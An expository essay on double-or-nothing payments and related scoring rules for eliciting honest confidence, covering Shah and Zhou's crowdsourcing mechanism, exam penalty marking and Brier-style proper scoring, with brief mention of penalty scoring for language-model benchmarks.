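# Double-or-Nothing Payments for Eliciting Honest Confidence, and Where They Fail

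## What a double-or-nothing offer reveals about confidence

A double-or-nothing payment pays someone for an answer and also shows something about how sure they are of it. The answerer starts with a sum of money and can either skip the question and keep the money or risk all of it on an answer. They double their money if the answer is right and lose it all if the answer is wrong.

A double-or-nothing offer is useful to payers because ordinary payment rewards guessing. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, studied this problem in crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people over the internet to label images or transcribe speech. These workers are usually paid per completed task, so they earn more by answering everything, and the payer cannot tell which answers are guesses. Examiners, people who run forecasting contests and people who test language models have the same problem.

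The idea that a stake can expose doubt is old. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant described betting as the usual test of firm belief and observed that a person may be persuaded enough to bet one ducat but not ten (passage reprinted on the economics site Econlib, 2011). The double-or-nothing offer fixes the ratio between what the person can win and what they can lose, which lets the payer put a number on the doubt.

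### The threshold

Suppose you hold 10 cents. If you skip the question, you keep them. If you answer, you have 20 cents when you are right and nothing when you are wrong. Let *p* be your confidence, the probability you give to your answer being right. The expected payment for answering is 20*p* cents, which is more than the 10 cents you keep by skipping exactly when *p* is greater than 1/2. At a confidence of 0.6, you expect 12 cents from answering and should answer. At 0.4, which can happen when there are three or more possible answers, you expect 8 cents and should skip. At exactly 1/2, the expected payment is the same either way.

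The calculation assumes that you are risk-neutral, meaning that you care only about expected payment and value 10 cents the same as a coin flip for 20 cents. The cut-off is then 1/2 whether the stake is ten cents or ten ducats. Kant's bettor, who balks at the larger sum, either dislikes risk or, as Kant thought, has reconsidered because more was at stake.

The payer can move the cut-off by changing the prize, so that a right answer multiplies the sum by 1/*T* instead of by 2. Someone who holds a sum *s* then expects *ps*/*T* from answering, which is more than *s* exactly when *p* is larger than *T*. For *T* = 0.8, the ten cents become 12.5. A person at 0.7 expects 8.75 cents from answering and skips, while a person at 0.9 expects 11.25 and answers. Only the fairly sure should take the risk, because the prize is smaller than under doubling while the possible loss is the same. The sum doubles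 only when *T* = 1/2, but Shah and Zhou use the name "double or nothing" for the whole family.

On a yes-or-no question, a person's confidence in their preferred answer is always at least 1/2, so plain doubling never gives a risk-neutral person a reason to skip. A payer who wants to screen out hesitant people on such questions has to set *T* above 1/2.

Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible when honest behaviour earns the highest expected payment. Here honest behaviour means answering above *T*, skipping below it and, when answering, giving the answer you think likeliest. (The last part comes free, since *ps*/*T* grows with *p*.) A flat 10 cents for every answer, right or wrong, fails the test, because a skip earns nothing and a blind guess earns 10 cents. Shah and Zhou prove that every incentive-compatible rule must satisfy one equation:

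*T* × (payment if right) + (1 − *T*) × (payment if wrong) = payment for skipping

For a single question, the double-or-nothing offer is the only incentive-compatible rule that pays nothing for a mistake. Answering and skipping must have the same expected payment at a confidence of exactly *T*. If answering paid more there, it would still pay more slightly below *T*, where the payer wants a skip, and if it paid less, skipping would still pay more slightly above *T*, where the payer wants an answer. If a wrong answer earns nothing, the expected payment for answering at *T* is *T* times the prize, so the prize must equal the skipping payment divided by *T*.

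### One bit per offer

The payer sees only whether a person answers or skips, which is one bit of information. At *T* = 1/2, a person with a confidence of 0.51 and a person with a confidence of 0.99 both answer, so the payer can't tell them apart. Yet the more confident person expects to earn 19.8 cents and the less confident one 10.2 cents, just 0.2 cents more than a skip would have paid. Near the threshold, choosing wrongly between answering and skipping costs almost nothing on average, so people are likely to choose carelessly there.

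How much the payer loses by getting only one bit depends on how they will use it. In a parallel problem in machine learning, called *classification with rejection*, a program sorts items into classes and may decline to decide. The best policy there, Chow's rule, is also a threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the program should name a class once the probability passes 0.8, and whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 doesn't change the decision. Similarly, a payer who will keep every label above 0.8 and throw away the rest only needs to know which labels pass 0.8, but someone deciding how much flood insurance to buy needs the probability itself.

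It may also be better to ask people a rough question about their confidence rather than a precise one, if they have only a rough sense of how sure they are. Shah and Zhou treat a worker who knows their exact confidence as a mathematical idealisation, and cite psychological work on how coarse human judgement is.

A payer who wants more than one bit of information can make more offers. In *BitBets*, a pen-and-paper scoring system for forecasting tournaments, a player can take a series of bets on the same prediction. Each bet wins one point if the prediction is right, and if it is wrong the bets lose 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The cut-offs for accepting them are therefore 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on. A player whose confidence is 0.89 should take the first four bets, which together win 4 points or lose 15, and refuse the fifth, which would risk another 16. Those choices place the player's confidence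 between about 0.89 and 0.94.

### Honest confidence and calibrated confidence

Everything so far concerns honesty, meaning that a person acts on the probability they really hold. Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. If you give a hundred answers at a confidence of 0.8 and about eighty are right, you are calibrated at that level. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so you can't judge it from a person's choices alone, let alone from one choice.

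How sure people feel can easily differ from how often they are right. Someone might feel 90% sure on a certain kind of question but be right only 60% of the time. They are offered a choice between keeping 10 cents and answering for 12.5 cents if right and nothing if wrong. They honestly expect to average 11.25 cents by answering, so they answer, but they actually average 7.5 cents and would have done better to keep the 10 cents. The payer also does badly, because four in ten of these answers are wrong despite the threshold of 0.8. An underconfident person who feels 70% sure but is right 90% of the time honestly skips such questions, so the payer never receives answers that would usually have been right.

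The payment therefore affects how people act on a belief but largely leaves the belief's accuracy unchanged. Gneiting and Raftery say that scoring rules encourage careful assessment as well as honesty, and money at stake may well make a person think longer. Repeated losses may also teach something if the person learns which answers were wrong. But extra thought does not supply missing knowledge, and a single offer gives no feedback until after the choice.

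Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a forecaster who reports the historical record for the date is calibrated by construction, but such forecasts often lack sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is. Similarly, a worker who answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin and reports a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, but the answers are useless.

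### The same offer as a marking scheme

Relative to the 10 cents already held when the offer is made, a right answer gains 10 cents, a wrong answer loses 10, and a skip changes nothing. In units of ten cents, these outcomes are +1, −1 and 0. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome, or changing the unit, doesn't affect which choice has the higher expected payment, so the cut-off is still 1/2. Answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 1/2.

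Teachers have used this rule for a century. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces "right minus wrong" marking to a 1920 article by William McCall. The rule is now also used to score language models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 6,000 factual questions and noted that a model that skipped every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested. Such a model is like the person who takes the 10 cents every time. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, is 67 out of 100, so skipping every question now falls far short of the best result.

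The general offer translates in the same way. With *T* = 0.8, the gains and losses on 10 cents are plus 2.5, minus 10 and zero, or plus one, minus four and zero after a change of unit. For any threshold the penalty comes to *T*/(1 − *T*) points for each point that a right answer earns. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose exactly this rule for testing language models, with the threshold written into the question. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

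Shah and Zhou's equation can also be used in reverse, to work out the threshold an examiner has set, perhaps without meaning to, from the marks for a right answer, a wrong answer and a skip. All the exam rules in the table below except the true-or-false one come from the review by Kanzow and colleagues.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Skip | Answer when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double or nothing on 10 cents | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
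| The same with *T* = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Right minus wrong | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Five options, correction for guessing | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| True or false, half-point penalty | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Right minus three times wrong | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right minus wrong, with credit for a skip | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

Some of these thresholds are too low to ever make skipping a question worthwhile. The correction for guessing on five options sets the threshold at 0.20, which is the success rate of a blind guess, so a candidate who wants the highest expected score never gains by skipping. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) shows that this holds for such formulas in general. The half-point penalty comes from a real exam that the blogger Yvain took and described in *Shut Up And Guess*. It sets a threshold of one third, but on a true-or-false question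 a candidate's confidence in the likelier answer is always at least one half. Answering "don't know" was therefore always a mistake, though Yvain's classmates kept doing it. A penalty for errors elicits an honest "I don't know" only if it is large enough to put the threshold above the chance rate.

The two forms are equivalent in expected payment, but people may react differently to losing a point than to failing to keep 10 cents. The forms also differ in practice because crowdsourcing platforms, as Shah and Zhou note, let a payer withhold money but not impose a fine. A payer there has to use the form in which the worker starts with something to lose.

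### Two other ways to pay, and where the defenders part

The main alternative to the double-or-nothing offer is to ask people for a probability and score it. A scoring rule is proper if stating your true belief gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. The oldest example in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) is Glenn Brier's 1950 rule, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a payer gives you a dollar minus that penalty, and you believe an answer is right with probability 0.7. Your expected payment is 79 cents if you state 0.7, but 75 cents if you state 0.9 or 0.5.

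A double-or-nothing offer is a proper scoring rule. If people stated their confidence as a number and the payer applied the threshold *T*, every number above *T* would earn the same, so the rule would be proper but not strictly proper. Shah and Zhou do call their payment strictly proper, because they ask people only to answer or skip, which leaves no number to misreport.

Another approach keeps the scoring rule but pays in chances of winning a prize. If the dollar rule would have paid 79 cents, the person instead gets a 79% chance of winning a dollar. Anyone who wants the dollar prefers a larger chance of winning it, whether or not they like gambling.

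That last proposal addresses a worry about attitudes to risk. A cautious person with a confidence of 0.6 may keep the 10 cents, and the payer will mistake this caution for ignorance. Kanzow and colleagues make this objection to right-minus-wrong marking, where a candidate's willingness to answer depends on personality as well as knowledge, and they recommend removing penalties. Shah and Zhou reply, for their own setting, that if a worker does tens or hundreds of tasks a day, each worth a few tens of cents, hourly earnings will soon settle near the expected value. This seems reasonable for such workers, but much less so for a student with one final exam.

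Shah and Zhou multiply the factors from question to question, and their proof assumes that a worker's chance of being right on one question doesn't depend on whether they are right on the others. This assumption fails for a worker who suspects they have misread the instructions, because a misreading could make several answers wrong at once. Rules that add up a separate reward for each question avoid the problem, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the questions are related.

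All these payments also require someone to know the right answer eventually. Someone paying a forecaster can wait for the event. Someone paying crowdsourcing workers mixes in unmarked gold-standard questions, whose answers are already known, and pays based on those alone. If the answer key contains an error, a worker under additive payment loses the reward for one question, while a worker under multiplicative payment can lose everything above the minimum.

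## The case for double or nothing over many questions

A payer with one question chooses only the threshold and the sum at stake, but a payer with many questions must also decide how to combine the results. Shah and Zhou argue for multiplying rather than the more obvious method of adding up a separate reward for each question. Under multiplication, every answer puts the whole sum at risk again. Their main result is that multiplying is the only incentive-compatible way to pay if the payer also requires one further condition, which Shah and Zhou consider very weak.

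### How the payment works

The setting is a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a worker receives a batch of *N* questions and may answer or skip each one. The payer has scattered *G* gold-standard questions at random among them. Workers know how many there are but not which ones. Once a worker has finished, the payer looks only at the gold-standard questions and gives each a factor: 1/*T* for a right answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer. The payer multiplies the factors together and scales the result:

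payment = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × *T^G* × (product of the *G* factors)

Someone who skips every question has a product of 1 and earns a bonus of (maximum − minimum) × *T^G* on top of the minimum. Each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*, so *G* right answers bring the payment to the maximum. One wrong answer makes the product zero and leaves only the minimum.

In Shah and Zhou's example, *T* is 1/2, there are three gold-standard questions, and the bonus ranges from zero to 80 cents. The bonus therefore starts at 80 × (1/2)³ = 10 cents. It doubles with each right answer on a gold-standard question and falls to zero after any wrong one. When they tried the rule on Mechanical Turk, the bonus always started below 10 cents. One task was to sort 126 flags by continent, with eight gold-standard questions. The bonus started at 0.2 cents and doubled with each right answer on those eight,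 so a perfect worker earned a bonus of about 51 cents.

They told workers that a skip leaves the bonus unchanged. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS, where they presented the rule in 2015, objected that this was untrue because every skip shrinks the final reward. Both descriptions fit the formula, since a skip leaves the current sum alone but gives up a chance to multiply it. In the example, one skip lowers the best possible payment from 80 cents to 40.

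### A worked example

Suppose a worker has to name the breed of the dog in each of three photographs, A, B and C, and all three are gold-standard questions. The worker's confidence in their best answer is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The table uses the 10-cent starting payment and the doubling rule from Shah and Zhou's example.

| Photographs answered | Chance of being paid | Payment in that case (cents) | Expected payment (cents) |
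|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |
| A and B | 0.54 | 40 | 21.6 |
| A, B and C | 0.216 | 80 | 17.28 |

The worker does best by answering A and B and skipping C, which is the honest choice at a threshold of 1/2. Answering C as well would double the prize but cut the chance of winning it by more than half.

The honest choice is best only on average. This worker gets nothing 46% of the time and 40 cents otherwise. Answering A alone would lower their expected payment by 3.6 cents but cut the chance of losing everything to 10%, which a person who dislikes risk might well prefer. If the payer knows exactly how a worker values money, Shah and Zhou can adjust the sums to make honesty the best choice again. The chance of losing everything also grows with the number of gold-standard questions. A worker with a confidence of 0.9 on all eight gold-standard flags should answer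 them all, and would lose the bonus 57% of the time.

### Why honest answers earn the most

Suppose first that every question is a gold-standard question, and that the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent. The chance that all their answers are right is then the product of their confidences. If the bonus starts at *k* and the worker answers questions with confidences *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

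expected bonus = *k* × (*p*₁/*T*) × (*p*₂/*T*) × …

Each answer multiplies the expected bonus by *p*/*T*, while a skip multiplies it by 1. The worker should therefore answer when their confidence *p* is above *T* and skip when it is below. In the example, the multipliers are 1.8 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.8 for C. As with a single question, the most likely option gives the highest expected bonus.

Usually the payer knows only some of the answers, and the worker can't tell which. The worker's best strategy is still to answer when their confidence is above *T* and skip when it is below. This strategy has the highest expected bonus for every set of *G* questions that might be the gold-standard ones, so it is also best on average over all those sets.

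A payer who thinks the rule too generous to people who skip might want to increase the reward for a right answer relative to a skip. The same NIPS reviewer suggested doing this by raising the factor for a right answer to some power *k*. Shah and Zhou replied that only *k* = 1 keeps the rule incentive-compatible. A right answer would multiply the bonus by 1/*T^k*, so the worker's cut-off for answering would move from *T* to *T^k*. With *T* = 1/2 and *k* = 2, a right answer would quadruple the bonus, and workers would gain by answering at any confidence above 1/4.

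### Why one mistake has to cost everything

Taking away the whole bonus for one mistake may seem harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no milder rule both rewards honesty and meets their no-free-lunch condition. That condition requires that a worker who attempts at least one gold-standard question, and gets every attempted one wrong, receive only the minimum payment. On its own, the condition seems to allow a bonus for a worker with two right answers and one wrong answer, but the requirement to reward honesty rules that out.

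The proof starts from the equation for a single question, *T* × (payment if right) + (1 − *T*) × (payment if wrong) = payment for skipping. With several gold-standard questions, Shah and Zhou show that the equation must hold for each question separately, whatever the results on the others. This needs proof because workers choose before they know how their other answers have turned out, so the equation might have had to hold only on average over those results.

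When a worker's confidence on a question is exactly *T*, answering and skipping it must give the same expected payment for each result on the other questions, and two questions are enough to show why. Suppose a worker answers the first question with confidence *p*, which is above *T*, and has confidence exactly *T* on the second. An incentive-compatible rule must make answering and skipping the second question equally good. Let *a* be the expected gain from answering the second question rather than skipping it if the first answer is right, and let *b* be the gain if the first answer is wrong. Then *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = 0. This must hold for every *p* above *T*. Setting *p* = 1 shows that *a* is zero, and any other value of *p* then shows that *b* is zero too. With more questions, the left-hand side becomes a polynomial in several confidences. It must equal zero over a whole range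 of them, which is possible only if all its coefficients are zero.

The argument uses an example with three gold-standard questions and a minimum payment of zero. In this example, pay(wrong, right, skip) is the payment to a worker who gets the first question wrong, gets the second right and skips the third.

1. By the no-free-lunch condition, pay(wrong, skip, skip) = 0.
2. The equation for the middle question says that *T* × pay(wrong, right, skip) + (1 − *T*) × pay(wrong, wrong, skip) = pay(wrong, skip, skip) = 0. Neither payment can be negative, so both are zero.
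3. The equation for the last question says that *T* × pay(wrong, right, right) + (1 − *T*) × pay(wrong, right, wrong) = pay(wrong, right, skip) = 0. Again both payments are zero.

So a worker with two right answers and one wrong answer gets nothing, although the no-free-lunch condition doesn't cover that case directly. A worker who has made one mistake and skipped the rest gets nothing. If that worker instead answers another question with confidence *T*, the expected payment must be the same as for skipping it, which is zero. Since the payer can't fine anyone, even a right answer must then earn nothing. The argument works for any order of the results and any number of gold-standard questions.

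The same equation determines the payments to workers who make no mistakes. If skipping all three questions earns *k*, then one right answer and two skips must earn *k*/*T*, because the payment for a wrong answer is zero. Two right answers and one skip must earn *k*/*T*², and three right answers must earn *k*/*T*³. Since *k*/*T*³ is the maximum payment, *k* is the maximum times *T*³. With *T* = 1/2 and a maximum of 80 cents, the payments can only be 10, 20, 40 and 80 cents.

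The mathematics is sound, so anyone who wants a milder rule has to reject the no-free-lunch condition. Shah and Zhou call the condition extremely mild, arguing that a person who guesses on two-option questions gets about half of them right, so it usually won't apply. But it also applies to a careful worker who answers one gold-standard question, gets it wrong and honestly skips the others. The proof starts from that case. One of the NIPS reviewers asked why the condition did not cover only workers who get every gold-standard question wrong. Additive payment would also satisfy that version, so multiplying would no longer be the only option. A payer who thinks the careful worker deserves something for the skips therefore has a good reason to prefer another rule.

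### What additive payment costs

Additive payment can use the same threshold. For each gold-standard question, the payer gives the maximum payment divided by *G* for a right answer, *T* times that amount for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. In the example, these rewards are 26.7 cents, 13.3 cents and zero. Each question is then a small double-or-nothing offer, so workers still earn the most by being honest. Shah and Zhou object that this pays far too much to people who contribute nothing. The next table gives expected payments in cents, again with three gold-standard questions, a threshold of 1/2 and a maximum of 80 cents.

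| Worker | Additive payment | Multiplicative payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gets all three right | 80 | 80 |
| Answers A and B, skips C | 53.3 | 21.6 |
| Skips everything | 40 | 10 |
| Guesses at random between two options | 40 | 10 |

Under multiplicative payment, the guesser earns 80 cents if all three guesses are right, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise earns nothing. Adding gold-standard questions makes guessing even less profitable. With ten questions and the same 80-cent maximum, the guesser earns less than a tenth of a cent on average, while under additive payment they still average 40 cents.

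Part of this saving comes from paying everyone less. The honest worker's expected payment also falls, from 53.3 cents to 21.6, so a payer who wants to keep such workers may have to raise the maximum. Restoring the expected payment to 53.3 cents would take a maximum of about 198 cents, and a guesser would then expect about 25 cents. That is still well below 40 cents, so multiplying separates honest workers from guessers better than adding does, but the difference is much smaller than in the table. The honest worker would also still get nothing 46% of the time, whereas under additive payment they always keep at least the 13.3 cents for skipping C.

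Shah and Zhou also prove a more general result about spammers, their term for workers who answer at random without looking at the question. They compare all incentive-compatible rules with the same threshold, minimum payment and maximum payment, including rules that break the no-free-lunch condition. Of these rules, multiplicative payment gives the strictly lowest expected payment to a worker who skips any given number of gold-standard questions and guesses the rest. It also gives the strictly lowest payment to a worker who gets at least a given fraction of the attempted questions wrong.

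The result about guessing follows from the same equation. If the minimum is zero, a wrong answer can't earn less than zero, so a skip must earn at least *T* times what a right answer would have earned. A worker who skips *A* questions and gets all the others right must therefore earn at least *T^A* times the maximum. If each question has *m* options, the chance of guessing the other *G* − *A* questions correctly is 1/*m*^(*G* − *A*). Every incentive-compatible rule must then have an expected payment to this worker of at least

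maximum × *T^A* / *m*^(*G* − *A*)

Multiplicative payment reaches this lower limit because the worker gets nothing if any guess is wrong. In the example, someone who skips one two-option question and guesses the other two can expect to earn 80 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 10 cents. No rule with the same maximum payment could give them a lower expected payment and still elicit honest confidence.

Real spammers may not choose each option equally often. One could tick the first box every time, which would work well if the first box were usually right. In their reply to the NIPS reviewers, Shah and Zhou say that the result covers any strategy that ignores the questions, as long as the payer shuffles the options or the right answers are spread evenly among them.

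### If the aim is effort

Besides spending little on spammers, a payer might want to get people to try. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies an instructor who can't see whether a student has worked and can only test the student with two-option questions. Working on a question takes effort and either reveals the answer or teaches the student nothing.

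For one question, a double-or-nothing offer is the cheapest way to make the effort worthwhile. If the effort costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, the student should get *c*/*q* for admitting ignorance, twice that for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Suppose the effort costs the student the equivalent of 5 cents and succeeds half the time. The payments are then 10, 20 and zero cents. A student who makes no effort gets 10 cents. A student who works gets 20 cents half the time and 10 cents the other half, which averages 15 cents, or 10 after subtracting the cost of the effort. Working is then exactly as good as not working, so a smaller prize would not make the effort worthwhile.

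Hartline and colleagues consider two simple rules for scoring many questions. One adds up separate scores and limits the total to the allowed range. The other gives zero after any wrong answer and otherwise doubles the score with each right answer until the student has a set number right. If that number is the total number of questions, the doubling rule is Shah and Zhou's payment with a threshold of 1/2. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best possible rule could. In the proof, they use addition for questions that take little effort relative to the chance that the effort succeeds, because the total score is then fairly predictable. They use doubling for questions where effort rarely succeeds and a lot of it is needed relative to that chance.

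The proven fraction is only 1/1,091, so the theorem gives no practical guidance on how well either rule would work in a real class. It does mean that Shah and Zhou's uniqueness result does not show that multiplying is best for every purpose. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) is less favorable to plain averaging. It studies the common practice of spot-checking one of several submissions and grading the person on that one, which in expectation is the same as averaging separate scores, and finds it "very far from optimal" for motivating effort.

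### More than one level of confidence

A payer who wants to know more than whether someone's confidence is above *T* can offer several levels, such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure", as well as a skip. Shah and Zhou extend their rule to this case. The payer has to choose two kinds of threshold:

- *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the boundaries between neighbouring choices. A worker should skip below *T*₁, mark "moderately sure" between *T*₁ and *T*₂, and mark "absolutely sure" above *T*₂.
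- *S*₁ and *S*₂ compare each level with a skip. If "absolutely sure" and a skip were the only choices, a worker should mark "absolutely sure" above *S*₂ and skip below it. *S*₁ does the same for "moderately sure", so it is equal to *T*₁.

*S*₂, the confidence at which "absolutely sure" is as good as a skip, must be lower than *T*₂. At *T*₂, "absolutely sure" is as good as "moderately sure", which is better than a skip, so "absolutely sure" must also be better than a skip.

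Suppose the payer sets *S*₁ = *T*₁ = 0.5, *S*₂ = 0.6 and *T*₂ = 0.8. A skip has a factor of 1, as before. The payer gives a factor of 0 for a wrong answer marked "absolutely sure", so the factor *x* for a right one has to satisfy 0.6*x* = 1, which makes it 5/3. Let *u* and *v* be the factors for a right and a wrong answer marked "moderately sure". At a confidence of 0.5, this level must be as good as a skip, and at 0.8 it must be as good as "absolutely sure":

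0.5*u* + 0.5*v* = 1

0.8*u* + 0.2*v* = 0.8 × 5/3 = 4/3

The solution is *u* = 14/9 and *v* = 4/9. At a confidence of 0.8, "moderately sure" has an expected factor of 0.8 × 14/9 + 0.2 × 4/9 = 12/9 = 4/3, as required. The expected factors at other confidences are as follows.

| Confidence | Skip | "Moderately sure" | "Absolutely sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
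| 0.7 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

"Moderately sure" works like insurance. The worker earns slightly less for a right answer than at the higher level, but keeps four ninths of their bonus after a wrong answer instead of losing it all. However, choosing the level that matches their confidence raises their expected bonus only slightly. A worker who is 90% confident but marks "moderately sure" loses about 4% of their expected bonus.

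This rule is also the only one available under a weaker no-free-lunch condition, which requires the minimum payment only if the worker marks every attempted gold-standard answer "absolutely sure" and gets them all wrong. With two confidence levels, each question has five possible results, each with its own payment. The thresholds give three equations relating these payments, and a fourth equation sets the payment for a wrong answer marked "absolutely sure" to zero. Together, the equations determine the payments except for their overall scale, which the maximum payment sets.

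Shah and Zhou leave open how many confidence levels a payer should use. More levels give the payer more information, but workers take longer to answer, and people's choices between close levels are noisy.

Workers can also have partial knowledge that a confidence level can't express. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, let workers tick every option that might be right. For example, one worker may think an animal is a cheetah or a leopard, while another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each could give only one answer, they might choose "leopard" and "jaguar", but if they tick both possibilities, cheetah is the option they share. The payment again falls to the minimum if a worker leaves the right option unticked on any gold-standard question. Otherwise, each extra option ticked reduces the bonus by a fixed percentage.

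If that percentage is 20, a worker who thinks the chances are 60% cheetah and 40% leopard should tick both, because a guaranteed 80% of the bonus is better than a 60% chance of all of it. But a worker who thinks the chances are 90% and 10% does better by ticking only "cheetah", even though they haven't ruled out the leopard. Shah and colleagues prove that no payment can get people to tick every option they consider possible, however unlikely. They therefore assume that people treat very small probabilities as zero. With that assumption, their multiplicative rule is again the only incentive-compatible rule that meets a version of the no-free-lunch condition.

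### Why skipping everything must earn something

A worker who skips every question gives the payer no labels but still earns 10 cents in the example. Paying only the minimum whenever a worker has no right answers on the gold-standard questions would fix this, but Shah and Zhou prove that no incentive-compatible rule can do so. They call this requirement the strong no-free-lunch condition. It adds only one case to the original condition, a worker who skips all the gold-standard questions.

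A worker whose confidence is below *T* on every question should skip them all, but under the strong condition this earns only the minimum. If the rule ever pays more than the minimum, the worker has a reason to guess, because guessing might earn more. The equation from the uniqueness proof gives the same result. With a minimum of zero, if pay(skip, skip, skip) is zero, then pay(right, skip, skip) must be zero too, and so on up to pay(right, right, right), so even perfect work would earn nothing.

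Every incentive-compatible rule must therefore pay people who skip every question at least *T^G* times the difference between the maximum and minimum payments, on top of the minimum, where *T* is the confidence threshold and *G* is the number of gold-standard questions. Multiplicative payment pays them exactly this amount. With eight gold-standard questions and a threshold of 1/2, skipping everything earns 1/256 of the largest bonus. With three questions and a threshold of 0.8, it earns 51%, so a payer who wants only very confident answers needs many gold-standard questions to keep idle workers from earning much.

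A similar limit appears when workers can ask for help instead of skipping. In *Millionaire*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) worried that skipping leaves payers with too few labels, so they let unsure workers open a hint and then answer. Under their rule, a wrong answer still reduces the payment to the minimum. With the setting used in their experiments, each right answer after a hint reduces the bonus to about 62% of what it would have been without the hint. They found that no incentive-compatible rule could also pay only the minimum to a worker who opened a hint on every gold-standard question and got them all right, so they had to pay that worker something extra.

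Shah and Zhou did find that a weaker version of their strong condition works when the payer knows all the answers. This version requires honesty only from workers whose confidence is above *T* on at least one question. It still cannot be met if the payer knows only some of the answers, because the one question a worker is sure of may not be a gold-standard question. Honest skips on all the others would then earn nothing, so the worker has a reason to guess on them.

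If every question is a gold-standard question, however, the only rule that works is the multiplicative payment, changed so that a worker with no right answers gets only the minimum. In the example, one, two or three right answers without a mistake still earn 20, 40 or 80 cents, but skipping everything now earns nothing instead of 10 cents. A worker with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 should still answer A and B and skip C. But a worker with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 should now answer the first question, because doing so earns 8 cents on average, while answering two questions earns at most 4.8 cents and skipping everything earns nothing. The payer therefore saves the 10 cents but receives an answer that is probably wrong.

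Even this rule works only when workers choose between answering and skipping. If they could also mark levels of confidence, a wrong answer at any level would have to earn the minimum, so workers would always mark the level with the largest prize. A payer who knows all the answers also has no need to buy labels from a crowd. Shah and Zhou suggest that the rule might suit tests and forecasts of future events, where the payer knows every answer by the time payment is due.

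## The case for scoring a stated probability

Scoring a stated probability gives a payer more information than a single double-or-nothing offer does. The method grew out of weather forecasting, where the outcome is known within a day or so. According to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, W. E. Cooke began giving rough probabilities with forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. An American critic, E. B. Garriott, complained that the probabilities "would confuse even the patient interpolator".

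### A number that nobody gains by shading

The first well-known scoring rule for such forecasts came from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of the time led forecasters to "hedge". Forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather, so they might forecast something they didn't expect. Brier proposed asking for a probability and penalising the squared error.

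If your confidence is *p* and you state *q*, your expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

You can't change the first term, which comes from your own uncertainty. The second term is zero only if you state *q* = *p*, so you do best by reporting honestly. Border finds Brier's own argument for this hard to follow, but the algebra takes one line.

The squares are essential, because if the penalty were the plain difference between *q* and the outcome, anyone with a confidence above 1/2 would do best to state 1. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A person who gives every colour a probability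 of zero is off by only 1 in total, although one of the colours is certain to come up. With squared differences the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the first person gets the lower penalty.

Brier also showed how the penalty rewards skill. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecaster's average penalty was 0.19. The scale runs from 0 to 2 because Brier adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain. Stating 30% every time would have given an average penalty of 0.42, the lowest possible for a constant forecast. The forecaster did better by telling the wet occasions from the dry ones.

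Other people can also correct a record of stated probabilities. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, rain came only about half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more. A reader who knows this can treat "90%" from the same source as roughly an even chance. A payer who had only made double-or-nothing offers at a threshold of 0.8 would discover the same overconfidence above that threshold, but could not adjust the forecasts below it.

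Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, came to the squared penalty through betting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, describe how he first treated a probability as a fair price. You name a price for a contract that pays 1 if an event happens, and an opponent chooses whether to buy from you or sell to you, and how many contracts to trade. If your prices are inconsistent, the opponent can guarantee that you lose money. For example, if you price both "rain" and "no rain" at 0.6, the opponent sells you both for 1.20, and you get back 1 whether or not it rains.

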